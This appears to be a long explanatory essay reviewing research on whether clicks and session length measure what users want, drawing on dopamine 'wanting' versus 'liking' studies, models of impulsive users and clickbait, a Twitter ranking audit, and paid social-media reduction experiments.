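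Some researchers read the dopamine evidence more narrowly. *Putting desire on a budget* describes experiments by Salamone in which changing dopamine altered how much effort animals would make for the food they preferred, but not which food they preferred when all of it was freely available. Watching the next video in a feed takes almost no effort, so on this account dopamine may have little to do with which video somebody picks. It could still affect how much they watch, since the mutant mice ate and drank more than ordinary mice.

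### Cues that attract in their own right

*Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (Meyer, Lovic and colleagues, 2012) pooled data on 1,878 rats. In each trial, a lever slid into the cage for eight seconds, and then a food pellet dropped into a cup. The rats didn't need to touch the lever to get the food. By the fourth and fifth days of training, some rats (sign-trackers) went to the lever and pressed it when it appeared, others (goal-trackers) went to the cup, and the rest switched between the two.

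Meyer and colleagues scored each rat from −1 (all cup) to +1 (all lever) by averaging three measures: which response it made more often, which it made on a larger share of trials, and which it made sooner. They classed rats that scored 0.5 or higher as sign-trackers and rats that scored −0.5 or lower as goal-trackers.

Goal-trackers and sign-trackers know equally well that the lever predicts food, but sign-trackers also come to want the lever itself. They learn a new task better than goal-trackers do when the only reward is seeing the lever. According to *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, sign-trackers keep approaching the lever even after the food has lost its value.

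Cues can also make animals work harder for the reward. Wyvell and Berridge (2000), in *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, trained rats to press a lever for sugar and, separately, to associate a 30-second light with free sugar. They then injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens and tested the rats without giving them any sugar. The light triggered more lever pressing with the drug than without it, but the drug did not make the rats like sugar more. The rats had never before pressed the lever while the light was on, so habit can't explain the increase.

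Many neuroscientists hold that dopamine instead signals how far a reward exceeded expectations, which helps animals learn. If so, an animal's dopamine response should move from the food to the cue that predicts it as the animal learns. The review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* reports that this happens in sign-trackers but not in goal-trackers, although both learn the prediction. This is hard to explain if dopamine only serves learning. The dispute matters less for media than for neuroscience, since neither side equates dopamine with pleasure.

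A red notification badge resembles the lever in that it comes before the reward and often predicts it poorly. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, report that rats are drawn more strongly to a cue that leads to food half the time than to one that always does. An app that often disappoints people might therefore attract them more than a reliable one, although rats are only a rough model of people waiting for messages.

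### How repeated exposure can strengthen wanting

Robinson and Berridge combined these findings into a theory of addiction in 1993. The usual explanation was that people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue in order to avoid withdrawal. But cocaine causes fairly mild withdrawal, and many people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Incentive sensitisation is meant to explain this as follows:

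1. A vulnerable person takes a drug repeatedly, with breaks in between.
2. Their dopamine system becomes more reactive to the drug and to anything associated with it. It can stay that way for years after they stop.
3. Since dopamine drives wanting, those cues set off stronger and stronger urges.
4. Liking does not grow along with wanting, and may stay the same or fall.

The urges come in bursts and depend on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette for most of a long flight, but begin to as landing approaches.

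Some critics object that many drug users enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge agree, and accept some of the blame for the misunderstanding, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking going down. They claim only that wanting grows out of proportion to liking. They also stress that most people never reach this point. Even among people who try heroin, only 25–40% become addicted.

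### Evidence from people

The clearest human evidence that dopamine can create new urges comes from treating Parkinson's disease. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Some patients crave another medicine, L-dopa, and take far more than their doctors prescribe, yet they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. So people can develop an excessive want for ordinary activities, including going online. But in these cases a medicine acted on the dopamine system, and no one has yet shown that an app can do anything comparable.

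A ten-year study of drinkers is closer to what the theory describes. People who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. This is a problem for companies that hope to detect compulsive use with satisfaction metrics, because if these drinkers had rated each drink with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, their ratings might have looked fine throughout.

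Something like this may also happen without a drug, as in gambling. In brain scans, pictures of gambling set off stronger responses in the reward systems of compulsive gamblers than in those of other people. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* notes that gambling also separates the two processes in time, with wanting tied to the anticipation and liking to the outcome. But scans of people who already gamble compulsively can't show whether gambling changed their brains or they were different to begin with. Robinson and Berridge themselves now think that some people are especially vulnerable.

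Much of the human evidence relies on self-reports, and people can be wrong about what they want. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they had pressed them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Berridge and Robinson put quotation marks around "wanting" to mark this kind of motivation, which can act without a conscious desire. Questionnaires can record urges that people notice and pleasure that they remember, but not motivation that they aren't aware of.

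### Measuring both in social media users

Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, asked 411 people aged 18 to 30 separately about wanting and liking social media. Four statements were about pleasure, such as whether using social media was enjoyable, and four were about urges, such as a strong desire to check social media when they saw their phone. The two scores correlated at only 0.38, so many people who reported strong urges did not report especially high enjoyment.

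Wadsley and Ihssen predicted that wanting, but not liking, would be associated with frequent checking and with problematic use, which they measured by asking about nine symptoms such as withdrawal and conflict. Wanting was associated with both, but liking was the better predictor of how many hours people spent on social media. This gives some support to companies that treat watch time as a sign of enjoyment rather than compulsion. *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives* likewise found that time spent and frequency of checking were associated with different motives. Companies often report both as engagement, though frequent checking seems more worrying.

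Some of the survey's statements about wanting were about the desire to check, and people who check often would naturally agree with them, so the link between wanting and checking is less impressive than it sounds. The survey also took place between April and July 2020, when many people were stuck at home. Because it compared different people at one time, it can't show that using social media made anyone's wanting grow. A trial can follow wanting and liking in the same people over time, as researchers have done during a month of conversation with a relationship-seeking AI.

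Wadsley and Ihssen also tried to measure wanting without asking about it. Participants pressed keys to move towards or away from app logos on a screen. They were quicker to approach the logos of social networks than those of apps such as Maps and Weather, and participants with a stronger bias towards social networks checked them more often. But the bias was no stronger in people with more problematic use. Social media may have become attractive to nearly everyone, or people may simply react faster to logos they see many times a day. One earlier study of this kind linked a similar bias to Facebook addiction scores, but another found no link with failures of self-control.

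### Whether addiction is the right word

In 2023, the US Surgeon General warned that excessive social media use can affect the brain in ways similar to substance abuse. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood think such language misleads most users. They surveyed American adults and concluded that for most people heavy use comes from habit (Scimex, *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*). Judging by clinical symptoms, they estimate that about 2% of users are at risk of addiction (Ahene, *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media, study finds*). According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), people who believe they are addicted find it harder to control their use and feel guiltier about it.

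A habit in this sense is an automatic response to a situation, and it tends to occur when a person is paying attention to something else. Robinson and Berridge retell the story of a man who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that the man was smoking as he spoke. He had always lit a cigarette after eating, and had done so again without noticing.

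Robinson and Berridge argue that habit can't explain drug addiction, because addicted people show great ingenuity in finding money and dealers. By the same reasoning, most scrolling looks like habit, since opening an app in a lift takes no ingenuity. For habitual use, Anderson and Wood recommend changing notification settings, removing triggers and finding substitute activities rather than relying on willpower.

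Their argument against the word "addiction" seems right for most users. But 2% of the 121 million American Instagram users in their estimate is about 2.4 million people, although they say the figure may be too high. People who aren't addicted can also click on things they don't enjoy, so a lack of withdrawal symptoms is only weak evidence that people's clicks track their pleasure.

### When a click measures only wanting

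The same click can have quite different causes, and a server log doesn't distinguish between them.

| Why she opens the app | If the videos got worse, she would | What she might say in a survey |
|---|---|---|
| She expects to enjoy it | Open it less | That she enjoys it |
| A notification sets off wanting | Keep opening it, perhaps for a long time | That she feels an urge, if she notices it |
| Habit | Keep opening it, mostly when distracted | Very little |
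| Her sister sends her messages there | Keep opening it while her sister does | That she needs it |

Clicks and return visits don't measure wanting alone, because most people also act out of habit or practical need, and disappointment affects what they click next, as when they learn that a channel bores them. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes that wanting and liking should generally rise and fall together, and diverge only in certain situations, above all addiction. A return visit usually provides more information about liking than a first click does, because the person has already tried the thing, though this is less true if a notification brought her back.

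A company could check this with its own users by adapting experiments that take away a reward's value. It could find people who have rated several videos from one channel as a waste of time and see whether they still click on its new videos. If they stop, their clicks reflect what they like. If they continue, something else is driving the clicks, and the company would need to ask them or experiment further to tell wanting from habit.

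How well clicks track liking also depends on what the system chooses between. Suppose a platform tries five thumbnails for the same video and keeps the one that gets the most clicks. The video is no more enjoyable with one thumbnail than with another, so the extra clicks come mostly from wanting. This can happen even if none of the viewers is addicted. When the platform chooses between different videos, some of the clicks reflect what people expect to enjoy. We can't infer how many from the correlation of 0.38, because Wadsley and Ihssen compared people with one another, whereas a feed chooses between videos for one person. To find out, the platform would have to ask the same viewer how much she enjoyed each of many videos, including some she would not have clicked on.

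## Why a longer session can be a worse one: a model of the divided user and a test on Twitter

A viewer can enjoy every video she picks and still watch for too long. The tenth video may be as good as the first, but by then she has had enough, or it is past midnight. Neither her ratings of each video nor the length of her session would show when she should have stopped.

### An illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each of the first three videos in a session is worth +2 to a viewer, and each later one is worth −1. After each video, she continues with probability p. She always sees the first video, then sees the second with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. Her session therefore averages 1/(1 − p) videos, and its average worth is 2(1 + p + p²) − p³/(1 − p).

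| Probability of continuing, p | Average number of videos | Average worth of the session |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.25 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −1.9 |

Up to about p = 0.6, longer sessions are better for her because she is less likely to leave before seeing all three good videos. Beyond that, the extra bad videos harm her more than the extra good ones benefit her, and above about 0.87 she would be better off not starting. A company that measured only session length would think it had made its service four times as good by raising p from 0.6 to 0.9.

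No value of p serves her very well. If she could simply stop after the third video, every session would be worth 6.

### One user, two decision-makers

The illustration doesn't explain what determines p. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) offer an account of why people continue when they would rather not. They start with a party guest who has eaten most of a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, while she is hoping he will move it away from her. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

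Their model splits the user into an impulsive side and a deliberate side, which they call System 1 and System 2. A session goes as follows:

1. The deliberate side decides whether to open the app at all. It correctly forecasts what the whole session will be worth on average, including the part it won't control.
2. The user consumes an item. If the item appeals to her impulsive side, she goes straight on to the next one.
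3. If it doesn't, her deliberate side decides whether to stay or leave.
4. The platform sees how many items she consumed and nothing else.

The platform's only goal in this model is to make the user happy. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out advertising to show that even a well-meaning company can harm its users if it assumes that whatever people do is what they want.

Four quantities determine how the session turns out:

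- v is the average value of an item while the user is still interested.
- W is what she would get from doing something else for as long as one item takes.
- q, the span, is the probability after each item that she is still interested.
- p, the moreishness, is the probability that an item hooks her impulsive side.

She stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. Once her interest has run out, she can only leave when an item fails to hook her. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, which give her nothing and cost her W each. So:

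- average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- average net worth = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the session's net worth would be negative, the user doesn't open the app, so its length and worth are both zero. More span or more moreishness lengthens the session, but more moreishness lowers its worth unless the content improves in some other way.

### Three ways to get a session of five

Suppose W = 1 and a company's sessions average two items. The company tries three different changes, and each raises the average to five.

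| Service | Value v | Span q | Moreishness p | Average length | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interest lasts longer | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Padded | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The company would record the same average for all three changes, although one more than doubles what the user gets and the others take away three-quarters of it. The padded service doesn't depend on the user having an impulsive side. For example, a cookery channel might spread a recipe over five videos when one short video would have done, so a viewer who wants the recipe has to watch them all.

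Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, when the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best content available, it is always either more moreish or has both a longer span and a lower value.

In the model, if a company starts from the original service and raises only moreishness, the average session grows from two items to six as p rises from 0 to 0.8, while its worth to the user falls from 4 to 0. Above 0.8 she stops opening the app. The company would therefore see engagement rise until she quit. This may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

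The user quits abruptly only if she accurately forecasts how long she will stay. If she keeps underestimating this, she could go on opening the app for years even though it leaves her worse off. The model also leaves out habits that build up over time, which the researchers acknowledge may be a large part of why people overuse these services.

Another objection, which a hedonist could raise, is that the model treats the deliberate side's preferences as the user's real ones. It therefore gives a video no value once that side has lost interest, though she may still be laughing. If each extra video gave her pleasure worth 0.8, it would leave her only 0.2 worse off, and a session on the moreish service would be worth 3.4 instead of 1, much closer to the original 4. How bad an over-long session is therefore depends partly on how much weight momentary pleasure deserves.

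### When engagement and utility rise together

Kleinberg and colleagues state that the misalignment "is not universal". If a company's changes raise both the value and the span of its content, and none of it is moreish, then longer sessions are better.

Even moreishness can be good for users when it comes with enjoyment, as in a well-paced thriller. Suppose q is 0.5 and v is 3 + 2p, so that items which hook people more are also more valuable to them. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the average session grows from two items to three and its worth rises from 4 to 5. After that the worth declines, reaching zero at about p = 0.88, when sessions average 9.5 items. Session length rises throughout, so a company could not tell from it that it should stop at 0.5.

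They also prove a limit on how much the user can lose when content is chosen for engagement. Suppose that no content has a moreishness above a, and that every item's value is within b of some figure v₀. If L is the average session length with the content that is best for the user, she loses at most 2bL + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a). With a and b both 0.1, v₀ = 3 and L = 5, she loses at most about 1.3 out of roughly 10.

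The guarantee is of limited use to a video platform, because it requires everything on offer to be about equally valuable, in which case people would hardly need recommendations. With b = 1 in the same example, the possible loss is above 10, which is most of what the session could be worth. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a platform that fails them may still be serving people well, but it can't conclude this from its engagement data.

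To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a small share of users after their sessions and comparing satisfaction with session length. Satisfaction eventually rises with length if span exceeds moreishness and falls if moreishness exceeds span, because the stronger of the two probably kept an unusually long session going. A company can also check how many people open the app. If fewer people do so while sessions get longer, moreishness is a likely cause.

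The design of an app matters as well as its content. Autoplay makes a video more moreish without changing the video, and a reminder to take a break makes it less so. A page of thumbnails can be moreish even if each one is fairly harmless. If each has a 10% chance of hooking the user's impulsive side, a page of ten has a 65% chance. More choice also helps the user find something good, so some number of thumbnails is best for the user, and a company that tests for engagement will tend to show more than that. Kleinberg and colleagues found exceptions, because a user who fears getting hooked is quicker to leave.

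### Whether feeds drift towards the impulsive

The model does not specify how much online content is like chips and how much is like salad. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that feeds lean towards chips for structural reasons. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system that learns from behaviour therefore learns these reactions best. It then shows people more content that triggers such reactions and trains on their responses. Across millions of users, she argues, this produces collective harms such as hostility between political groups.

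Her argument implies that better AI may not solve the problem by itself. If clicks are the wrong target, more data about clicks and more accurate predictions of them do not help, and may make things worse. In the table of five-item sessions, for example, a system that predicted session length perfectly would still rate the three changed services as equal.

Lerman presents no new data, though, and the first step of her argument needs it most, because considered choices can be predictable too. For example, a person who has watched every episode of a history series will very likely watch the next one. She also extends the argument to anxiety and eating disorders among teenagers, while noting that researchers still dispute whether social media causes them. She recommends following the same people over time and measuring their wellbeing directly, which would also test her own theory.

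### How creators respond to the ranking

So far we have treated the set of videos as fixed. In reality people make videos in order to be recommended, and they change what they make when the ranking changes. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study this as a game between two or more creators. Each decides how much quality to put into an item and how many tricks to use, such as a sensational headline. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort and users dislike them. Span corresponds to quality in this game, and moreishness to tricks.

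The platform shows each user the most engaging item that she would still rather watch than leave. Suppose that adding tricks takes creators no effort, that engagement is quality plus tricks, and that an item is worth quality − tricks + 1 to the user. The 1 is what she gets from an item with neither quality nor tricks.

Under engagement ranking, a creator who uses fewer tricks loses to one whose item is similar but has more. Creators therefore add tricks until the user is about to leave, and her payoff is 0. If the platform instead recommends items at random, neither quality nor tricks improve a creator's chances, so creators bother with neither and the user's payoff is 1.

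Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is worse for users than random recommendations whenever all users tolerate tricks equally and content made without effort is worth something to them. If such content is worth nothing or less, users gain nothing from either method. The first result depends on creators making something watchable when they have no reason to try, which is plausible for people posting about their day but much less so for documentaries.

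When there are two types of user, who differ in how much they tolerate tricks, engagement ranking beats random recommendations in some constructed examples where the types are fairly similar, and does worse in others where they are further apart. A likely reason it can do better is that a creator who wants to keep the less tolerant users has to use fewer tricks, which also benefits the more tolerant users who see the same item.

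Another of their results is that quality and tricks tend to rise together. A creator who uses more tricks has to offer more quality, or users will leave. So we should expect to see some carefully researched videos with lurid thumbnails, and viewers can't avoid tricks by looking for good work.

Oddly, this means that if all users are alike, the average quality of what they watch falls when tricks are harder to pull off, because creators spend more of their effort on tricks. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms might raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as Twitter did, since creators would no longer need to work out how to game them. But higher quality would not necessarily leave users better off. Quality is highest when tricks take no effort, and the tricks then cancel out everything users would have gained. Lerman is more convincing when she says that an engagement-maximising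 feed remains misaligned even if everyone can read its code.

In the model, companies have one selfish reason to care about quality. When users differ widely in their tolerance, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, because it gives creators a stronger incentive to make good things. But platforms cannot observe quality directly, so ranking by it is difficult.

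### An audit of Twitter

These models show what can happen, but not how large the effects are on a real feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and main analysis, and *PNAS Nexus* published the audit in 2025.

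In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then judged these roughly twenty tweets in random order. They said how the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Some took part more than once, which brought the total to 1,730 completed surveys.

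The chronological feed was a sensible comparison because it reflects people's own choices about whom to follow. If users saw angry tweets only because they chose to follow angry people, the tweets in both feeds would be equally angry.

| | Chronological feed | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Author seemed at least slightly angry | 18% | 26% |
| Reader felt at least slightly angry | 15% | 20% |
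| Reader felt at least slightly happy | 44% | 46% |
| Reader wanted tweets like it | 63% | 65% |
| Reader did not want tweets like it | 13% | 13% |
| *Political tweets only:* | | |
| Hostile to the opposing side | 37% | 44% |
| Reader wanted tweets like it | 60% | 56% |
| Reader did not want tweets like it | 16% | 22% |

Milli and colleagues predicted that engagement ranking would leave readers happier and less angry, since Twitter wants people to come back. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that failed. Readers reported more of all four emotions surveyed: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. They also felt worse about the other side after 38% of political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 34% in the chronological feed.

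Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking. The audit suggests that this extra time goes to tweets that people want only slightly more than those in a chronological list, and to political tweets that they want less. That is a small gain for a system with so much data about its users. Still, people wanted nearly two-thirds of the tweets the ranking selected, and about 30% of the feeds contained no political tweets.

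Some of the difference between the feeds may have causes other than predicted engagement. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds, roughly 8% of the total, and 151 times in the chronological ones. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its code to promote his tweets, which he denied.

Immorlica and colleagues used the same survey data to look for the link their model predicts between quality and tricks. They treated an author's anger as the trick and the number of likes as the quality, and found a weak positive correlation, 0.13 in the ranked feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones. This gives the model little support, because likes are themselves a kind of engagement and the correlation may only mean that angry tweets attract more of them.

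People can also engage with unwanted political posts for reasons that have little to do with impulse. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a newer study, found that the feed amplifies posts that conflict with many users' own values, particularly those of Democrats. It proposes that Democrats often reply to such posts to object, and that the algorithm learns from the replies to show them more. The researchers have not yet tested this causally. If the explanation is right, these users may have no internal conflict about replying. They object deliberately and would do so again, but the algorithm still treats their replies as a sign that they want more such posts.

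### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets a different way. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the resulting feed.

The selected tweets were happier and less angry, sad and anxious than those in Twitter's ranking. They were also less partisan and contained less hostility between political groups. Some of this is almost automatic, since people who have just said a tweet made them angry are less likely to ask for more like it. Still, the results show that asking a simple question selects quite different tweets than ranking by engagement does.

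Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under engagement ranking. A feed like this could be more pleasant to read but still leave people hearing mostly from those who agree with them.

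This result complicates the idea that reflective preferences correct tribal ones. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preference did. People may be uncomfortable favouring their own race when they stop to think about it, but comfortable favouring their own party.

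This drawback may be avoidable. Many tweets tied, because participants had only three answers to choose from and most often said yes. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more of their own side than before. This method adds the researchers' judgement about what is good for society to the users' wishes, but only where users have expressed no preference between two tweets. The pool of tweets was also small, and about half of it came from Twitter's engagement ranking. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would be glad to read.

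A real feed would probably do somewhat worse than the ranking in the audit. The researchers had each participant's answer for every tweet they ranked, but a platform would have to predict users' answers for tweets they hadn't been asked about, and some of those predictions would be too high.

### What ratings of single tweets leave out

Participants in the audit judged tweets one at a time and never had to decide when to stop, which is the decision the divided-user model is mostly about. Someone could sincerely want each of 200 tweets and still regret the hour she spent on them. The extra time people spend with engagement ranking might come from a longer span of real interest or from moreishness, and the audit's results don't show which.

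The answers also can't be combined into a measure of wellbeing. Engagement ranking made readers both angrier and happier, and the survey doesn't show how much happiness would make up for a given amount of anger. Some anger may even be good for a person, if it is about a real injustice and she acts on it. The survey also recorded feelings straight after each tweet, from people who were paid $10 to take part and had to answer several questions about each one. Outside the survey, they might have scrolled past most of these tweets in a second.

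Small effects of this kind could build up over months or disappear by the next day. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, in which changing the ranking had no significant effect, over up to three months, on how people felt about the other party. Over a longer period, the algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people follow accounts that it has shown them. The participants in the Twitter study were also younger than Twitter users in general, and 77% leaned left.

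The largest gap is W, the value of what people would otherwise have done with the time. A tweet that someone wants may still be worse for her than the walk or sleep it replaced, and she can't easily judge this while looking at the tweet. Economists have studied this more directly by paying some people to use social media less and comparing them with others who carried on as usual.

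## What happened when people were paid to use social media less

If the time people spend on Facebook were a good measure of how much it benefits them, people who stop using it should feel worse. Comparing users with non-users can't show whether they do, because loneliness or anxiety may lead people to use social media more. Economists therefore paid a randomly chosen group of people to stay off Facebook.

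### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow have led the largest of these trials. The first ran for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) report in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* that people who deactivated Facebook spent more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarised. Their self-reported wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

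*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two later and much larger trials, run before the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. They paid a randomly chosen 27% to leave for six weeks and the others to leave for only the first week, so the results show the effect of five extra weeks away. After the election, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the three answers into one index.

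Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The reported statistics imply 95% confidence intervals of about 0.03 to 0.09 for Facebook and 0.01 to 0.07 for Instagram. The Instagram result is less certain than its interval suggests, because the researchers tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the Instagram effect missed the threshold they had set in advance.

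| Difference in mood or wellbeing | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Five extra weeks without Instagram | 0.041 |
| Five extra weeks without Facebook | 0.060 |
| College graduates compared with other people | 0.09 |
| Earning $50,000–100,000 compared with less than $50,000 | 0.16 |
| Average psychological intervention, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness | 0.27 |
| Worsening of distress among Americans aged 18–24 from 2008 to 2022, on a different questionnaire | 0.37 |
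| Republicans compared with Democrats | 0.48 |

Leaving Facebook therefore improved people's mood about 22% as much as the average psychological intervention, and leaving Instagram about 15% as much. A person with the median mood would move past about 2% of other people. On the original five-point scale, the average change across both trials and all three emotions was 0.038 points. That is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes", with everyone else's answers unchanged.

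An average this small can hide larger effects on some people. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111, while no other group in that trial showed a clear change. The Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results need to be replicated, though the Instagram result fits an existing worry about the app and young women.

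The trials count against the idea that more use means more wellbeing, but they don't support the claim that social media makes most users miserable. Heavy users did not gain significantly more from leaving than light users did, which is some evidence against the view that each extra hour does a fixed amount of harm.

### Where the time went

A trial of leaving Facebook compares Facebook with whatever people do instead, which is the W in the divided-user model. In 2018 participants reported doing more offline. In 2020 the researchers could check how people used the time, because about a quarter of participants let them track their phones. Leaving Facebook cut use of the app by 37 minutes a day but cut total time on phone apps by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram cut use of that app by 20 minutes a day, and people spent all of that time on other apps, including TikTok, YouTube, Twitter and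 Snapchat.

So the Instagram trial mostly compared Instagram with other apps. If those apps affect mood in much the same way, the trial would show little effect even if all of them together did people considerable harm or good. It also doesn't show how people would have felt if they had spent the 20 minutes walking, since most of them apparently didn't.

Deactivation also ends the use that people benefit from. To find out whether people use an app too much, a trial should reduce their use without ending it.

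### Separating habit from self-control

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults in which people were paid to use social media less. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers wanted to separate two causes of heavy use. Habit formation means that using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that a person uses it more today than they would have chosen in advance. Someone can have either without the other. For example, a person who practises the piano every evening may find it harder and harder to skip and be glad of it, which is habit formation without a self-control problem.

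To measure habit, the researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This suggests that habit played a part, because people with no habit would have gone straight back to their old level.

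Participants predicted this lasting effect quite accurately but hardly acted on it. They knew about the bonus three weeks before it began and could have made cutting back easier by starting early. In those weeks, they reduced their use by only about 12% as much as the researchers' model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account.

To measure self-control, the researchers gave another randomly chosen group a way to set daily time limits for each app, without paying them to use it. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit. People who always stick to their plans would have no reason to want such limits, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained them and kept those limits through the last weeks of the study. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give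 up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

The study's best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because the study's model also counts the effect of habit. If someone stops overusing an app today, they want it a little less next month, and so use it less then too.

The bonus results allow a rough check. Each minute that people gave up in one three-week period lowered their use in the next by about 19/56, or 0.34 minutes. In the period after that, about 6 of the remaining 12 minutes came from the 19-minute cut, which leaves about 0.10 for each of the original 56. If the direct effect keeps shrinking at that rate, it adds up to about 0.48. When someone permanently stops overusing the apps, the total reduction T is then the 22 minutes plus the habit effect of T itself:

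T = 22 + 0.48T, so T ≈ 42 minutes.

This is fairly close to the model's 48. By the same reasoning, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as habits weakened, but it declined slightly. The researchers suggest that people lost some motivation, which could have hidden the growth. Still, the experiment measured the 16% directly, while the 31% depends on a model whose main prediction about the limits did not show up in the data.

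The 31% estimate may also be too low. The researchers assumed that the limits removed every self-control problem, and their estimate rises when they adjust the sample to resemble American adults in general. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal, and a limit feature that people had to find in a settings menu would probably do less.

The average also covers very different people. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes a day for 13%. A company that shortened everybody's sessions by a third would annoy the first group and do too little for the second. Limits that people choose for themselves avoid this, and the experiment's limits helped most where people had said they wanted to cut down.

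Using the apps less improved wellbeing about as much as leaving Facebook altogether had. The bonus raised an overall wellbeing index by 0.09 standard deviations, and the limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly in either group. People had more control over their phones, which many of them wanted, but were not noticeably happier. A hedonist and a desire theorist could therefore reasonably disagree about how much the experiment helped the participants.

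### Why people want to be paid to leave

Economists often value a free service by asking for the smallest payment a person would accept to give it up. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that, by this measure, Americans gain $50 billion to over $300 billion a year from individual platforms. They estimate that the loss from overuse is much smaller, at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year nationwide. On these figures, people use social media too much but still gain a lot from it.

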